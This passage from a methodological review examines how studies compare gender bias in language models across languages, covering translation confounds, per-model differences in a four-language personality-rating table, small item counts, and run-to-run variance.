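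Even a reliable difference doesn't establish that a model is fairer in one language. Item scores in English had a correlation of 0.48 with scores after rewording but only 0.23 with scores after translation. In Hindi and Spanish, scores before and after rewording had correlations above 0.8, so the models had stable preferences in these languages, but on different items from those in English. Most of the items are also about subjects other than gender, such as race and religion. Kumar removed 14 Swahili and 13 Spanish translations because their two versions had become identical, mostly because the pronoun no longer showed gender. Only 15 English items have versions that differ only by a pronoun, and all 15 are about professions, so most of them probably disappeared from the Swahili and Spanish tests.

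Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, kept the prompts in English and changed only the language of the reply. They asked GPT-5 mini to write persuasive messages to men and women in 16 languages, and another model rated the differences in style. When they resampled the scored pairs of messages, the size of the gender gap did not differ significantly between many of the languages, although the gap in Chinese was larger than in every other language except English. This is good evidence about the effect of the reply's language, but only one model wrote the messages, and people who want a reply in Chinese usually ask in Chinese.

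The effect of a language can also depend on the model. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, asked six chat models to rate a newly hired person on a personality questionnaire in four languages. The models were given only whether the person was male or female. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more emotional three of the models rated the woman than the man.

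| Model | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Claude had its largest gap in Korean, where the other two models had their smallest. Earlier studies used a separate model for each language. If a tester had done the same, using Claude for Korean and GPT for English, Korean would have seemed to increase the bias.

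Choi and colleagues ran the questionnaire 400 times for each gender, model and language, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. But the emotionality score uses only 16 statements, and repeated runs don't show whether 16 others would give similar results. For Claude, the statements with the largest gender gaps in English were mostly different from those in Korean (rank correlation 0.26) but similar to those in Japanese (0.83).

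Other recent comparisons control less well for the choice of sentences. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven models the same scenarios in English and Mandarin, and the average size of the gender effect was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin. The gender results cover only five scenarios, or 55 combinations of model and scenario. The average is also calculated without regard to the direction of each effect, so noisier answers in Mandarin would raise it even without more bias.

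*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) compared GPT-4's answers in five languages on the first 100 items in each category of a question-answering test. On questions that gave too little information to answer, the gender bias score was 0.22 in Arabic and 0.16 in Chinese and French. That difference is a net six answers in 100 at most, and the first 100 items may not represent the rest of the test.

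With chat models, testers also have to repeat each question, because the answers can change between runs. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), one model had an average bias score of 0.22 on a Filipino question about gender and emotion, but two of its runs scored −1.00. Software such as *GenderBench* (2025) can repeat prompts and calculate confidence intervals.

Few of these studies repeat a language comparison with a different type of text, although doing so changed the Japanese and Russian scores in 2022. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) shows that the type of text still matters. In English, the models' stereotype scores were 0.5 to 0.8 on a task with explicit questions about gender, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about zero in news. In Chinese, the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 and differed little between the explicit task, stories and news. A tester who used only news would therefore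 find more stereotyping in Chinese than in English, while one who used only the explicit task might find the opposite.
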